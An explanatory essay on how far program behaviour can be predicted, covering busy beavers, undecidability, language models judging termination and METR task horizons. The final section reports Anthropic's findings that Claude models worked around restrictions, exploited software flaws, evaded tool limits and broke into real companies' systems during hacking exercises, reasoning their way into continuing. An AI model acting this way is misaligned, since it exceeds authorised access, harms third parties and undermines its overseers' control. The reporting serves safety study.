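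Language model software also usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. This randomness is unrelated to undecidability, and operators can remove most of it by always taking the most likely token.

### Busy beavers

Very small programs can be extremely hard to predict. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. Each state is a pair of rules, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. The machines that run longest before stopping are called busy beavers. They run for 1 step with one state, 6 with two, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five.

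*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine that halts from a blank tape runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. There are about 17 trillion possible tables with five states, but most are duplicates with the states renamed or differ only in rules that the machine never uses. The proof establishes whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. Simple methods, such as looking for a repeating pattern, settled nearly all of them, but 13 needed proofs of their own. One of these 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10⁵¹ steps.

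A perfect halting checker is now easy to write for five-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape. The checker runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps, and if the machine hasn't stopped by then, it never will. No program can calculate this limit for every number of states, because the same method would then solve the halting problem.

With six states, the numbers become too large to write down. Four 2s stacked as powers, 2^(2^(2^2)), make 65,536. A stack of 65,536 twos makes a number, N, too long to fit in any book. In June 2025 a member of the collaboration known as mxdys showed that one six-state machine stops only after more steps than the value of a stack of N twos.

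Another six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect carries out this calculation:

```
n = 8
balance = 0
while balance >= 0:
    if n is even: balance = balance + 2
    else: balance = balance - 1
    n = 3 * n / 2, rounded down
stop
```

The values of `n` begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. The machine, Antihydra, stops only if odd numbers at some point outnumber even ones by more than two to one. In 2025 nobody could prove that this never happens, but it is very easy to forecast that it won't. Define the balance as twice the count of even numbers minus the count of odd ones, so that the machine stops if the balance falls below zero. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, like a coin toss, the balance rises by half a point per round on average, and the chance that it ever falls below zero from a balance of *b* is about 0.618 to the power *b* + 1. After some two billion rounds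 the balance was over a billion, which puts the chance below 1 in 10^200,000,000. The sequence isn't random, so this is a forecast and not a proof, but we can be more confident in it than in almost any forecast about a physical machine.

Standard set theory, which supplies the usual axioms of mathematics, cannot settle the behaviour of some large Turing machines. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 states. Johannes Riebel reduced this to 745 in 2023, and Rohan Ridenour to 643 in 2024. Such a machine can search for a contradiction in set theory, as the program described earlier does in Peano arithmetic. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but set theory can't prove that it does. The instruction table for 643 states would fit on a few pages, and Aaronson has guessed that there might be a machine with only 20 states whose behaviour set theory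 cannot settle.

### How often ordinary programs are hard

People found these champion machines by searching for extreme cases. Pérez-Acle instead generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, meaning that they opened the safe at some point. He then tried the simplest possible test, which was to run each program for a fixed number of steps and approve it if the safe was still shut.

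| Length of the test | Unsafe programs of 24 instructions that the test approved |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps or more | None |

A 64-step test missed two programs among all 2.2 million. Most unsafe programs opened the safe almost at once, typically between steps 2 and 6. Longer programs sometimes took longer, so the 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but nearly a third of those with 24. Any fixed step limit would miss some unsafe programs if the programs were long enough.

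Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". Programs that defeat a checker are common among those written to do so and rare among the rest. Two features of the experiment make the figures look slightly better than they should. He left out of the error counts any program that none of his methods could classify, and these may well include the hardest. Random instructions also rarely produce a long search, whereas people often write programs that perform one. His program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed a test of a million steps, but it would have passed whether or not the conjecture is true.

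A longer test also didn't help with every rule. The confidentiality test compared the reports that a program had published for the two secret memos after a fixed number of steps. Tests of 64 steps or more still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the cases that still failed after 1,024 and 4,096 steps. All of them published the same endless sequence for both memos, but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test ended.

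In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved more generally that halting is decidable for almost all programs in one standard model of computation. Their Turing machines have a tape with a left-hand end, and a machine that moves left from the first square falls off and breaks down. If a machine's table is filled in at random, each move is equally likely to be left or right as long as the machine keeps entering new states. Such a random walk eventually reaches the edge, and a machine with many states usually gets there before it repeats a state. About 92% of machines with 10,000 states fall off first, as do about 97% of those with a million states, and the share approaches 100% as the number of states grows. A checker can therefore run each machine until it stops, falls off or repeats a state, and abstain only if a state repeats.

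The result depends heavily on the model. If the tape is endless in both directions, the machine cannot fall off and the proof no longer works. In some programming languages the result is false. One example is a language that ignores everything after the word END. Every checker fails on some program like `contrary`, and if END is added to that program, the checker still fails whatever follows END. If the program and END together take 1,000 bits, the checker fails on at least one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the programs of any greater length. This share is tiny, but it does not shrink as the programs get longer.

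A result about "almost all programs" depends on how the programs are counted. In Python, for example, almost any random string of characters is a syntax error, so a checker that always answered "stops" would be right nearly every time. It wouldn't help anyone check real software, because people don't write programs by choosing characters at random.

### Language models that predict termination

Tests on programs that people wrote are more informative. *CWM* (2025), which introduces Meta's language model for code, tests whether models can tell if a program terminates. The researchers translated C programs from SV-COMP and another collection of termination problems into Python. For each program, the model had to either answer that it always stops or give an input on which it runs for ever. When allowed to reason first, CWM and the Chinese model Qwen3 were both right about 94% of the time on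 their first attempt. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because halting is undecidable.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on C programs from the same competition. With several attempts at each program, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old, would have come just behind the winning termination prover of 2025. The models did worse on longer programs. To show that a program can run for ever, they also had to describe the endless run in a form that a separate tool could check, and many of these descriptions were invalid even when the answer was correct.

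None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem, because the models are sometimes wrong. The tests also leave out the hardest programs, such as the Collatz program, because testers can't score an answer when nobody knows whether the program terminates. The test programs have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. A forecaster that is right 94% of the time on software of this kind is still useful for finding bugs, but a guarantee would require a proof that a tool can check.

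### Forecasts that the machine can read

A correct forecast can become false when the machine finds out about it. Here is a paperclip machine that always contradicts its forecaster:

```
forecast = read_message()
if forecast is "it will finish":
    stop at clip 19
else:
    make all 32 clips and stop
```

The machine stops early if the message is "it will finish" and finishes if the message is "it will not finish". A forecaster can still predict correctly by leaving the message blank and writing "it will finish" in a private notebook, because the machine runs to its last line when the message is blank. Someone who watches the forecaster type a message can also predict correctly how the machine will respond.

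Philosophers discussed this problem in connection with free will. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, even if physics is deterministic. In 1960 the British scientist Donald MacKay imagined a researcher who knows the exact state of a man's brain and works out what he will choose. The prediction is based on the man's brain before he hears it. If he hears and believes it, his brain changes and the calculation is out of date. MacKay accepted that the researcher could be right if he kept the prediction to himself.

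In 1965, Michael Scriven doubted that keeping a prediction secret was enough to stop someone from defying it. He imagined a person who wants to do the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts and who has the same information and ability to calculate. This person can work out the prediction and then defy it. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven had assumed that both have time to finish their calculations. The person has to complete the forecaster's calculation before acting, while the forecaster has to calculate everything the person will do, including that calculation. Either can succeed with enough extra time, but they can't both have more time than the other.

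The same race decided Pérez-Acle's test of defiant programs, in which only the slowest checker won. So a forecast hidden from the machine still works if the machine can't reproduce it. The forecaster may have a faster computer or information the machine lacks, such as how much wire is left on the spool.

A public forecast can still be correct if it is a probability and the reaction to it is gradual. Herbert Simon showed this in 1954 for election forecasts that influence how people vote, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar argument the same year. Suppose a machine that is told it will finish with probability *p* then finishes with probability 0.9 − 0.4*p*. A forecast of 90% would be wrong, because the machine would finish only 54% of the time. But a forecast of about 64% would be correct, since 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.64 is also about 0.64. In general, if the true probability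 changes without jumps as the forecast moves from 0 to 1, at least one forecast matches it. No forecast matches for the contrary paperclip machine because its reaction jumps.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

A forecaster can also correctly predict a result without knowing how it will come about. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of a chess game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and a much weaker opponent. We can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but we can confidently predict that he will win. We can also use chess ratings to estimate how well a player will do. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, with a draw counting as half.

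This prediction depends on knowing what the player wants. If someone has paid Kasparov to lose, his skill makes it more likely that he will lose convincingly. Similarly, if a capable AI is really trying to make the 32 paperclips we asked for, we can expect it to succeed, and the more capable it is, the more confident we can be. But we can't tell from its ability how it will make them, or whether it will damage something in the process.

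### Whether present agents finish their tasks

The research organisation METR measures AI agents' abilities by their 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

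An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take an expert 27 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of expert work. Under this model, the agent would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert about 9 hours, and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

The horizons are also less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of how long people need are all too high or all too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold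 increases.

Success also depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

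Undecidability can't explain these failures. Turing's theorem applied to the models of March 2025 exactly as it applies to those of November 2026, so it can't explain why the later ones finish much longer tasks. People have also completed most of the tasks. A better explanation is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for work like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

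Agents also fail by carrying on when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
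- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

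Anthropic had investigated four more serious incidents in September. It had given the models hacking exercises and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error they were online, and they broke into real companies' systems. In some cases the models tried to stop, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

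Anthropic attributed the models' part in the incidents to their tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and their willingness to risk harm to complete a task. It tested this by rerunning models from midway through the incidents with some of the evidence changed. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

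These habits vary between models, and training can change them. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training of Mythos 5, but adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced the biased reasoning. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

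Some of the uncertainty was due to chance. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the runs. When an agent draws its tokens at random, estimating how often it will do something takes many runs.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. It also no longer relies only on predicting what a model will do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person.
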